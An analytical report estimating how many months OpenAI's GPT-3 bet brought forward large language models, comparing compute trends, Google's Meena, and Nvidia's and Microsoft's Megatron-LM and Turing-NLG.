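# How much OpenAI's bet advanced the arrival of large language models

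## What OpenAI did, and what it means to ask when others would have done it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers. The American laboratory OpenAI built two of the early ones, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Google, its sister laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had the chips, money and engineers to build a model of GPT-3's size, but none of them had published one. How far OpenAI advanced the arrival of these models depends on when someone else would otherwise have built a comparable one.

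### How a language model works and what it costs to train

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The numbers that turn the text into those probabilities are the model's parameters. During training, developers run text through the network and keep adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the first GPT, wrote the aim as making this sum as large as possible:

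L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Flipping the sign and averaging over the tokens gives the loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so training data is as plentiful as text.

All the GPT models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Older recurrent networks processed a text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer instead uses attention, which determines which earlier tokens matter at each position and draws on them directly. Radford and colleagues chose the transformer because it handled connections across long passages better than recurrent networks did. It also suits large clusters of chips, since it can process all the positions in a training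 text at once.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That works out to about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Compute therefore grows with the size of the model times the amount of text. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

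### From GPT to GPT-3

The first GPT, released in June 2018, had about 100 million parameters and learned to predict text by training on some 7,000 unpublished books. Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for each task by training it further on labelled examples, and it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a "direct scale-up" of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data (40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages). It could answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way without fine-tuning, and OpenAI expected more compute and data to improve this. Citing the risk of misuse, the company withheld the full model at first and released larger and larger versions in stages, ending with the full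 one in November 2019. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had trained their own copy using free computing time from Google, according to interviews reported in Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*.

GPT-2 left much doubt about whether larger models would be worth building. Without fine-tuning, it correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Over the following year, other companies built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, but the 17-billion-parameter model scored just 1.5 percentage points higher than the 8-billion one on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Some researchers took that as a sign that multiplying hardware and data was the wrong approach. Even the writer Gwern Branwen, whose 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues at length for bigger models, had suspected from the models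 of 2019 and early 2020 that the gains were starting to shrink.

OpenAI had better evidence than a few benchmark scores. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss falls as a power law in its parameters, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth hardly mattered. They also found that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before it had learned all it could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their exponents as 0.73 for the growth of the best model size with compute and 0.27 for the best amount of data. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 5.4 times larger and not quite twice the text. Each doubling of model size or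 data lowers the loss by only a few percent, which helps explain why a single step up in size could look disappointing to anyone who hadn't fitted the whole curve.

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but was 117 times larger, and ten times the size of any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every word). OpenAI trained it on a cluster that Microsoft provided. The loss stayed close to the predicted power law for two further orders of magnitude of compute. The new ability was few-shot learning, in which a user puts some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the input text and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. With few-shot learning, GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, below the 36.6% of the best fine-tuned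 closed-book model. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, it beat the fine-tuned models.

None of this needed a new kind of network. Dario Amodei wrote in a press statement on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the team had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it, and that few-shot learning emerged from that. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that more parameters and more text had been enough.

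*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million), or $49 million including trial runs and failures ($15 million to $130 million). This was a lot even for OpenAI. When the team found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, they couldn't afford to train the model again. Google could afford it. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the computing power, data and engineers, and lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful and that scaling would pay off so predictably. OpenAI bet on both with GPT-3, so it makes sense to ask how long the others would have taken to make the same bet.

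### When GPT-3 was finished

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper was published. He allows three months for testing the model and writing up the results, so the paper could have come out about four months sooner, around January 2020. He has low confidence in this estimate.

There is good evidence of at least some delay. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out," and that the company had deliberately held the paper back for months. The paper itself only loosely constrains the date and doesn't single out October. Its web text runs into 2019, so training can't have ended much before then. Its comparisons include a Microsoft model announced in February 2020, so the team was still working on the paper that month.

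If the guess is right, GPT-3 was complete some three months before the scaling-law paper came out, although Brown and colleagues based their choice of a very large model and relatively little text on that paper's analysis. This is perfectly possible, since Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei co-wrote both papers. OpenAI's staff would then have had the scaling laws to work with in 2019, while a rival who relied on published papers got them in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 itself appeared.

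The same OpenAI employee described the wait as tense, because it would have been a setback if another laboratory had published first. So people at OpenAI thought, perhaps wrongly, that a rival might be close.

### Three different histories without the bet

"Without OpenAI's bet" can describe at least three different scenarios, and the date when others would have developed large language models may differ greatly between them.

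Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and kept it secret. The first model of this kind would still have arrived when it did, but the secrecy would have changed when someone else built one and when the public heard of it. Rivals might still have picked up rumours or hired people who had worked on the project. Cottier's estimate of how long others would have needed is for a similar scenario, in which OpenAI does the work but publishes neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling-law paper.

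Suppose instead that OpenAI stops after GPT-2 and never builds GPT-3. There are no rumours about GPT-3, and nobody has experience training a model like it. But GPT-2 is still public, and the scaling-law paper presumably is too, since its analysis came before GPT-3 and did not depend on it. Any laboratory could read the fitted curves and reach the same conclusion as OpenAI.

In the most drastic version, OpenAI never scales language models. It spends its compute on, say, robots or video games, and never produces GPT-2, the scaling laws or GPT-3. This version is closest to the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but it is by far the hardest to put a date on, because other laboratories drew on GPT-2 in designing their own models and an estimate would have to remove two years of that influence. The delay should be at least as long as in the version where only GPT-3 is missing, since rivals have less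 to go on.

Most of the available evidence, such as what researchers outside OpenAI recall about how GPT-3 affected their plans, is about what would have happened if GPT-2 had existed but GPT-3 had not. Using it to estimate what would have happened without either model will tend to understate OpenAI's influence.

### What counts as comparable

Estimating when another laboratory would have done it also requires a standard for what that laboratory has to build. Cottier counts a model as GPT-3-like if it is a dense network trained to predict text one token at a time, using at least 10²³ FLOP of compute and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. This compute threshold is about a third of what GPT-3 used.

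Compute is a better measure than the number of parameters. Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it took much more compute to train because DeepMind used far more text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists it at 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. The condition on data is needed because a developer could otherwise use up 10²³ operations by running a small model over the same text again and again. Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on any given word, are left out because they can have enormous parameter counts with modest compute.

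However, developers can waste compute, so a model may pass the test and still be poor. The definition doesn't require a model to be useful, so it need not be able to learn from examples in its input, write working code or hold a conversation. It doesn't require public access either, so a model that never leaves the company's servers counts the same as one that anybody can download. A laboratory could therefore have matched GPT-3 by this standard without having anything like its effect on the outside world.

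That effect did not follow automatically from the paper. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the paper arrived almost unnoticed, with no blog post from OpenAI and little interest from researchers. Public attention came about seven weeks later, in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of what the model could do.

### Lag, speed-up, advance and trend surprise

The lag between GPT-3 and a rival's comparable model is the simplest thing to measure, but it may understate how far OpenAI brought the technology forward. A laboratory that matched GPT-3 a year later had already seen that the approach worked, and might otherwise have taken longer or perhaps not started at all.

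A rival's speed-up is how much later it would have built its model had GPT-3 not existed. Nobody can observe this directly, so estimates have to come from people who were there, from signs that a project was already under way before May 2020, and from judgement.

Adding the speed-up to the actual date gives a rival's counterfactual date. The advance, meaning how much sooner the world's first GPT-3-like model arrived because of OpenAI, then follows from whichever rival would have been earliest:

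advance = minᵢ (Aᵢ + Sᵢ) − G

Aᵢ is the date of rival i's comparable model, Sᵢ is that rival's speed-up, and G is the date of GPT-3. As it stands, the formula describes a world where only GPT-3 is missing. For a world that also lacks GPT-2 and the scaling laws, each Sᵢ has to include the time the rival saved because of them.

Suppose one laboratory finishes its model 8 months after GPT-3 but would have taken 16 months longer without it, finishing at month 24. Another finishes at month 15, but it was already well on its way and GPT-3 saved it only 3 months, so it would otherwise have finished at month 18. The advance is 18 months, because the second laboratory would have finished first without GPT-3. Neither the shortest lag (8 months) nor the largest speed-up (16 months) gives the right answer.

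If GPT-3 delayed no rival and the list of rivals is complete, the advance is at least as long as the shortest lag between GPT-3 and a rival's model. Both conditions could fail. A laboratory that already had a nearly identical model in May 2020 might have decided that coming second wasn't worth a paper and spent more months making the result look new. In that case GPT-3 would have delayed the laboratory's publication. Or the laboratory might have dropped the project, so that its model has no publication date and is missing from the list.

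An estimate that looks only at the most likely rival will tend to overstate how far OpenAI brought the date forward, because another rival might have arrived first. Suppose two rivals would each have arrived after either 12 or 24 months, with even odds and independently of each other. Each would take 18 months on average, but the earlier of the two would arrive after 15 months on average, because the wait is 24 months only if both are slow. The error grows with the number of serious contenders.

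Trend surprise instead measures how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than one would have predicted by extending the earlier growth of training compute, without considering rivals' plans. If another laboratory had been a month from finishing the same thing, the advance would have been a month, even if GPT-3 was far ahead of the trend. GPT-3 could also have been exactly on the trend with nobody else close behind, particularly if OpenAI's earlier models had helped to set the trend. Cottier used the trend surprise as a starting point for guessing how much Google and DeepMind were sped up, then adjusted it based on what researchers had told him. That is reasonable when there is little other evidence, but the guess then starts from an average over many models rather than from what those two laboratories were doing.

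### Counting by training or by publication

The dates in the formula can be either the end of training or the day of publication, as long as they are all of the same kind. The two are easy to mix up, and doing so can change a lag by many months.

Rethink Priorities' summary table gives seven months as the time from GPT-3 to a better model, DeepMind's Gopher. It counts from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so the lag between publications is 19 months. The lag between the ends of training is 14 months, if GPT-3 was finished in October 2019. The seven-month figure measures how long after GPT-3's publication a better model existed anywhere, but it understates how far DeepMind was behind, whether we compare publication dates or the ends of training.

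Training dates measure the advance better than publication dates do, because they mark when a laboratory had the model, but they are often guesses, as GPT-3's is. Publication dates are exact, but they include the time each company chose to wait before publishing. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for about four months and DeepMind for nine. The lag between those two laboratories is therefore about five months longer when measured by publication dates than by training dates.

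## How far GPT-3 stood above the trend in training compute

GPT-3's trend surprise is how much earlier it appeared than the trend in training compute predicted. Cottier estimates it at 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The calculation needs little more than a list of past models with their dates and compute. But the trend can reasonably be drawn in several ways, and on some of them GPT-3 was on time or late.

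### From a trend line to an expected date

Cottier took his trends from a dataset kept by the research group Epoch AI. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, described an early version with 123 notable AI systems. They estimated the compute of each system's final training run and plotted its logarithm against the publication date. Since compute has grown roughly exponentially, the points scatter around a straight line. If the line stands at C₀ operations on date t₀ and compute doubles every d months, it reaches C operations on the date

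t = t₀ + d × log₂(C / C₀)

Sevilla and colleagues fitted one line to the largest systems, such as DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo programs. It starts at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2015 and doubles every 9.9 months. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP is 6.3 doublings higher, which the line reaches after 62 months, in November 2020. That would make GPT-3 six months early. Their line through all models since 2010 climbs faster, doubling every 5.6 months, but it starts so much lower that it doesn't reach GPT-3's compute until early 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3.

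### Cottier's three methods

Cottier first averaged the dates at which several such trend lines reach GPT-3's compute, and got June 2022. He gave this date only 30% of the weight, because a line through the average system reaches any level of compute later than the systems that use the most compute. Including the lines for large systems only partly corrects this delay.

His second method allows for unusually large systems. He saw from the plot for language models that systems about ten times above the line were common. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP when the line stood at about 10²². Seq2Seq LSTM, a translation model from 2014, was about 18 times above the line. So he found the date when the line reaches a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020, two months after GPT-3. He thought this method was closer to what he wanted to measure and gave it 50%.

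The allowance of ten is a judgement by eye, and the answer is sensitive to it. Google's translation system GNMT (2016) used about 350 times as much training compute as the trend line predicted. Cottier set it aside as too extreme, but with an allowance of 350, GPT-3 would have been well over a year late. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the compute used to train Seq2Seq LSTM nearly eightfold, which means large outliers were more common than Cottier's plot suggested.

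The last 20% is based on a remark by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in its direction "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have." Cottier turned this into an expected date of May 2021.

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Contribution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
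| Average trend | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Trend with a tenfold allowance | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | April 2021 | 10.9 | | |

Cottier gives the interval as 5 to 17 months after May 2020, and also as October 2020 to October 2022. The upper ends don't match, because 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021. October 2022 would be 29 months after, so the year is presumably a slip.

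### Changing the weights

The researcher's remark hardly affects the estimate. Without it, and with the other two methods in the same proportion, the average is 10.6 months. The balance between the two trend methods matters much more. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the tenfold allowance to the average trend adds 2.3 months. Equal weights for all three methods give 13 months. Dropping the average trend, on the view that it is the wrong comparison, gives 5 months, while dropping the tenfold allowance instead gives 20.

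Cottier's interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow, as he says himself, because the first two methods share their data and much of their trend, so an error in one will probably affect the other. He gave each method a margin of about ten months either way. If the three errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the margin on the weighted average would be √(3² + 5² + 2²) ≈ 6 months, which reproduces his interval. If the first two errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be about 3 to 19 months.

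Even the wider interval treats 25 months and 2 months as noisy estimates of the same quantity, although the methods concern different kinds of system. If we instead treat the weights as the probability that each method is the right one, and assume bell-shaped errors around each estimate, the 90% range runs from about 6 months late to 31 months early.

Another problem with the remark is that the researcher was talking about how much sooner rivals moved. Cottier admits that it isn't a direct claim about when people expected GPT-3. He then used the 11 months to help estimate the rivals' speed-up, which is a little circular, though the remark accounts for only 2.4 of those months.

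The trend lines are also fitted to models released after GPT-3, which nobody could have used for a forecast in May 2020. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 3.2-fold a year using data up to June 2020, and 4.1-fold using data up to May 2024. A tenfold gap takes 24 months to close at the slower rate and about 20 at the faster one. GPT-3 would therefore have been somewhat more surprising to a forecaster relying on the average trend in 2020 than it looks with later data.

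### The average system or the largest one

This report asks how much earlier the first GPT-3-like model arrived because of OpenAI's bet. The first model to reach any level of compute is almost certain to be unusually large for its time, so the largest systems are the better comparison. But there are few of them, and their growth is erratic. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-breaking systems because a few outliers tend to dominate. Including two versions of AlphaGo in their data, for example, lengthens the record's doubling time after 2015 from seven or eight months to about a year.

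GPT-3 was late relative to one well-known trend in the compute used to train the largest systems. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that this compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. By then, staying on OpenAI's trend would have taken a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute. At 3.4 months per doubling, the trend had passed GPT-3's compute almost two years earlier, some time in 2019.

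*AI and Compute* (2022), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says instead that the 3.4-month doubling continued more or less unbroken. Current data support neither view. Lyzhov had estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero (2017), which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/300 of that figure. In Epoch AI's table, the record for training compute rose 47-fold between GNMT in September 2016 and GPT-3 in May 2020, doubling about every eight months.

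Most of that growth came at the end. From May 2018 to September 2019 the record stood at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Then, within about six weeks, papers from Nvidia, Google and DeepMind raised it to 1.1 × 10²³, ending with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. GPT-3 nearly tripled the record seven months later. It was the last in a quick series of increases, and the other companies' papers had raised the record by a larger factor. After GPT-3 the published record didn't move for more than 14 months. That pause is weak evidence that GPT-3 came early, because DeepMind had finished the larger Gopher by December 2020 but had not yet published it.

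### Whether GPT-3 still looks early

GPT-3 can now be compared with more than six years of later models. Across 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year (90% interval: 4.3 to 5.2). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

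In an earlier analysis, with data to May 2024, Epoch AI extended a line forward from GPT-3 at 4- or 5-fold growth a year and came close to the compute of GPT-4 and of Google's Gemini Ultra. The same calculation also works in reverse. Starting from a later record model and going back at a steady rate gives a date for GPT-3's compute:

| Starting from | At 4-fold a year | At 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
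| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | February 2020 | July 2020 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, December 2023) | April 2020 | October 2020 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | March 2020 | December 2020 |

By this test, GPT-3 was between three months late and six months early. It used far more compute than the average notable model of its time, but it doesn't stand out among the largest. The test is somewhat biased toward finding that GPT-3 was on time, because OpenAI and its rivals chose the size of their later models knowing what GPT-3 could do. If GPT-3 led everyone to scale up sooner, the later models would have come sooner too, and GPT-3 would appear to be on trend even if it was early.

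Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from the arrival of the transformer in June 2017 to May 2024, roughly twice as fast as for notable models in general. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020 (90% interval: April 2019 to December 2021). Epoch AI suggests that language models grew so fast because they had started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. Companies had already paid for training runs of 10²³ FLOP for models that played video games. GPT-3 was unusual because OpenAI spent that kind of money on predicting text, though Google had come close to doing the same.

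### What Google had already spent on Meena

Google, a rival of OpenAI, had used nearly as much compute to train Meena before GPT-3 came out. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that Google trained Meena on 1,024 of its own TPU chips for 30 days, using 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP. Most of the team worked at Google and measured the company's models directly, so the figure is more reliable than most in this field. GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute, over 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia chips.

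Google was scaling up quickly. Its T5 model had used 4.05 × 10²² FLOP in September 2019, so Meena's run in December was also a 2.8-fold increase, and another increase of that size would have matched GPT-3's compute. Growth from Meena's publication at 6.9-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier models up to June 2020, would have reached GPT-3's compute in August 2020. At the slower 3.2-fold rate for notable models, it would have done so in December. By these estimates, GPT-3 was about two to seven months early, mostly well short of Cottier's 11 months.

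Google had also gone far above the trend before Meena. All three of the outliers that Cottier picked from the plot of language models were Google's, including GNMT, the biggest. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) finds that Google's AI laboratories led in training compute for much of the 2010s, and that OpenAI then rapidly matched the frontier DeepMind had set with AlphaGo. In 2019, Google would have been a reasonable guess for the next company to build an oversized language model.

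But Meena was a much smaller model, with 2.6 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, its compute corresponds to about 7 trillion tokens, some 24 times as many as GPT-3 processed. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the opposite in the same month: larger models trained on less data. Meena passes Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but he doesn't include it among his GPT-3-like models. Google had shown that it would pay for a run of this size, but it hadn't yet bet that a far larger model would be worth having.

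Excluding DeepMind, Epoch AI lists no Google training run larger than Meena's until September 2021, 19 months later. The models Google published in between used at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP. This is a good reason not to read the August 2020 date as a forecast of what Google would have done. A trend line shows roughly what developers could afford and had been willing to pay for. Cottier thinks OpenAI probably got ahead because it was willing to spend, and Google's behaviour after Meena fits that explanation.

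It is unclear whether Google trained Meena before or after OpenAI trained GPT-3. If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, as Cottier guesses, it came first. Patterson and colleagues date GPT-3's run to 2020, which would put Meena first. They give a month for each of Google's models but only a year for GPT-3, so they may have used the year the GPT-3 paper came out. Still, OpenAI supplied some of their data on GPT-3, so the 2020 date is a reason to be even less confident in Cottier's guess.

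### The dispute over a discontinuity

Some forecasters have asked whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity, a jump well beyond what earlier progress predicted. One of them looked at perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated directly from the loss, on an old test called Penn Treebank. The forecaster found that GPT-3 had jumped ahead by one or two years of ordinary progress, and considered this real but not very shocking.

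Others denied that there was any break in the technology, because GPT-3's loss was about what the scaling laws predicted. If better results came from spending more to move along a known curve, any discontinuity must have been in the spending. The size of that discontinuity depends on whether one counts parameters or training compute. GPT-3 had ten times the parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released only three and a half months earlier, but less than three times the training compute of Meena.

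Branwen thought perplexity was the wrong thing to measure. To him, GPT-3 mattered because performance kept improving with scale after many researchers had dismissed simple scaling, and because new abilities came with that improvement. He argued that nobody had predicted the perplexity at which a model would start learning from examples in its input. The forecaster replied that the claim was only about measured performance, and that perplexity often tracks more useful things. For example, in Google's tests of Meena, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

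The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Someone extending a graph in 2019 might have predicted GPT-3's loss quite well without knowing that reaching it was worth $12 million. Branwen's point matters more for dating the advance, because a rival had to think the model would be useful before paying for it.

The size of a jump also depends on which models happened to come out first, so a model should be compared with the trend and not just with the previous release. This issue came up when DeepMind published Gopher. If Gopher had come out one day before GPT-3, GPT-3 would have set no record and people would have credited the whole jump to DeepMind, although GPT-3 itself would have been the same. Similarly, if OpenAI had published GPT-3 early in January 2020, when Cottier thinks the paper could have been ready, it would have beaten T5's record for a language model more than ninefold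 by Epoch AI's figures. Because Meena came out first, the increase was less than threefold.

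## Nvidia, Microsoft and the smaller builders

Before GPT-3 came out, Nvidia and then Microsoft had published dense language models larger than any of OpenAI's. Nvidia's Megatron-LM (September 2019) had 8.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG (February 2020) had 17 billion. If the two companies had continued at that pace, one of them would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion between January and July 2021. This is the easiest forecast for a world without GPT-3, but its reliability depends on why Nvidia and Microsoft built these models and what a much bigger one would have cost them.

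### Megatron-LM and the memory limit

Nvidia designs the GPUs, the chips that many laboratories use to train neural networks. By 2019, language models were outgrowing the memory of a single chip, because training a model takes far more memory than storing it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, therefore needed at least 24 gigabytes, and Nvidia's V100 chip had 32. A model with 8.3 billion parameters needs about 133 gigabytes.

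In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) got around the limit by splitting each layer's matrices among several chips. The chips work on their pieces at the same time and combine their results four times per layer, twice while computing a prediction and twice while computing the corrections. This took only a few extra lines of code in PyTorch, a standard programming library. The team spread each copy of the model over eight chips and ran 64 copies at once, using 512 V100s in all. Each chip ran about three-quarters as fast as a chip working alone.

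That efficiency was the main result. Shoeybi and colleagues presented their work as a tool for people who wanted to train larger models, and they released the code. They trained the 8.3-billion model, a scaled-up GPT-2, to show that larger models were still worth building. It scored 66.5% on LAMBADA, the last-word test, against 63.2% for the previous best. The run covered about 157 billion tokens in nine days. That comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, one-fortieth of GPT-3's compute. (The chips actually did about 1.2 × 10²², because they recalculated some intermediate results to avoid storing them.)

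Shoeybi and colleagues called further scaling promising, partly because it would keep testing hardware and software. But they warned that a model with more than 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 chips in one Nvidia server had. Links between servers are much slower than links inside one. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Nvidia's code to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each chip performed about 5 trillion operations a second, less than 5% of its maximum. Nvidia had reached about 30 trillion per chip with the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

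### Turing-NLG and software for 100 billion parameters

Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft addressed the memory problem by reducing duplicate storage. In ordinary training, every copy of the model keeps its own full set of parameters, corrections and running averages. Their method, ZeRO, divides these among the copies, so adding chips also leaves more room on each one. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* released the first stage of this method in February 2020 in a free software library, DeepSpeed, and presented Turing-NLG as the model researchers had created with it.

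Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on 256 V100s. With Nvidia's code alone, it would have needed 1,024. Microsoft explains in its announcement, *Turing-NLG*, that it copied Megatron-LM's training schedule so that people could compare the two models. Both therefore processed 157 billion tokens. Training Turing-NLG used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-3's total, and would have taken about three weeks at the speed Microsoft reported.

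Turing-NLG was more than a software demonstration. It came from Project Turing, a Microsoft group that puts deep learning into products such as Bing and Office. The group argued that training one large model for many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each. It had also noticed that a larger model needed fewer labelled examples, a commercial advantage because labels are expensive. Needing fewer examples was part of the way to GPT-3's few-shot learning, but the group still fine-tuned Turing-NLG for summarisation and direct answers to questions. It offered the model only to a small number of academics, as a private demo.

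Microsoft was openly planning software for much larger models. In February 2020, it said DeepSpeed could already support 100 billion parameters, and that later stages would support 200 billion and eventually trillions. By May 2020, about two weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out, Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft had run a model with 170 billion parameters, almost exactly GPT-3's size, on 400 V100s. They were measuring speed and memory use, so they didn't train it to completion.

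Training it would have been slow, however. At the speed Microsoft measured, those 400 chips would have taken at least eight months to do as much computing as GPT-3 took, and the 256 chips that trained Turing-NLG would have taken about a year. Microsoft had supplied OpenAI's 10,000-chip cluster, so it had the hardware to go much faster, but its own researchers were publishing results from machines a small fraction of that size.

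Rajbhandari and colleagues considered roughly 100 billion parameters a reasonable target for hardware of the time, such as 1,000 V100s. They wrote that models would inevitably reach a trillion parameters, but that training one that large would probably take more than a year on existing clusters.

### Extending the line to 175 billion

Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG is one doubling in about five months. From 17 billion to 175 billion is another 3.4 doublings:

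log₂(175 / 17) ≈ 3.4

At five months per doubling, growth from 17 billion parameters in February 2020 to 175 billion would take about 17 months and end in July 2021. Starting from GPT-2 gives a faster rate, because the largest dense model grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in the year to February 2020. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, and at that rate the largest model would reach 175 billion in late January 2021. GPT-3 would have been 8 months early at the faster rate and 13 months early at the slower one.

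The same arithmetic works for training compute. Turing-NLG and Megatron-LM processed the same amount of text, so compute doubled from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, just as size did. GPT-3 processed nearly twice as much text as either, so its compute is 4.3 doublings above Turing-NLG's, while its size is 3.4 doublings above. Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model, 10²³ FLOP, is only 2.6 doublings above Turing-NLG's compute.

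| Models that set the pace | Target | Date reached | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Turing-NLG | 175 billion parameters | January 2021 | 8 |
| Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG | 10²³ FLOP | March 2021 | 10 |
| Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG | 175 billion parameters | July 2021 | 13 |
| Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG | GPT-3's compute | November 2021 | 18 |

The dates therefore depend as much on the choice of target as on the choice of line. They also all depend on a pair of models, and changing the doubling time by one month moves the July date by more than three months. The January date has a further problem because its line starts with GPT-2, which would not exist if OpenAI had never scaled language models.

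### Why the companies might not have followed the line

The cost of training a model grows faster than its size. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, doubling the parameters calls for about 2.6 times the compute. At the price per operation implied by Cottier's figure of $12 million for GPT-3, Turing-NLG's training run would have cost about $600,000. A research group might easily get that much for a demonstration, but twenty times as much would probably need approval from someone who expected a return.

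Nvidia and Microsoft also didn't need 175 billion parameters to show off a chip or a software library. A model built for that purpose has to be bigger than a rival's or too big for older software. Turing-NLG met both conditions with 17 billion parameters.

In August 2020, commentators were already arguing over whether OpenAI's faith in scaling mattered beyond the short run. Some thought other companies would have reached GPT-3's size one paper at a time, at most a few years later. These companies could see that bigger models did better, and they didn't need a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million on a better product. Others argued that companies often ignore such opportunities. Many could have profited from image-recognition neural networks years before AlexNet, the 2012 program that made the method famous, but hardly any tried until the computing cost about $1,000.

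The AlexNet comparison is a good reason to doubt that commercial motives would have produced large language models as early as they arrived. It applies less to Microsoft, which by 2020 had built a record-breaking language model, seen that it needed less labelled data, and written software for models several times larger.

A smaller next step seems more likely than a jump straight to 175 billion parameters. If Microsoft had trained a 100-billion-parameter model, the size its software team was aiming for, on the same 157 billion tokens, it would have needed 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 V100s could have supplied that in a little over a month. The model could have appeared in late 2020 or early 2021 and would have fallen just short of Cottier's threshold. How soon a larger one followed would have depended on whether this one impressed anyone.

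### What Nvidia and Microsoft built after GPT-3

By late August 2020, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a new dense model even as large as Turing-NLG. In September, Microsoft described a trillion-parameter model as a "near-future reality", but it was announcing new features of its DeepSpeed training software, not a model. The first dense model larger than GPT-3 seems to have been PanGu-α, from China, in April 2021.

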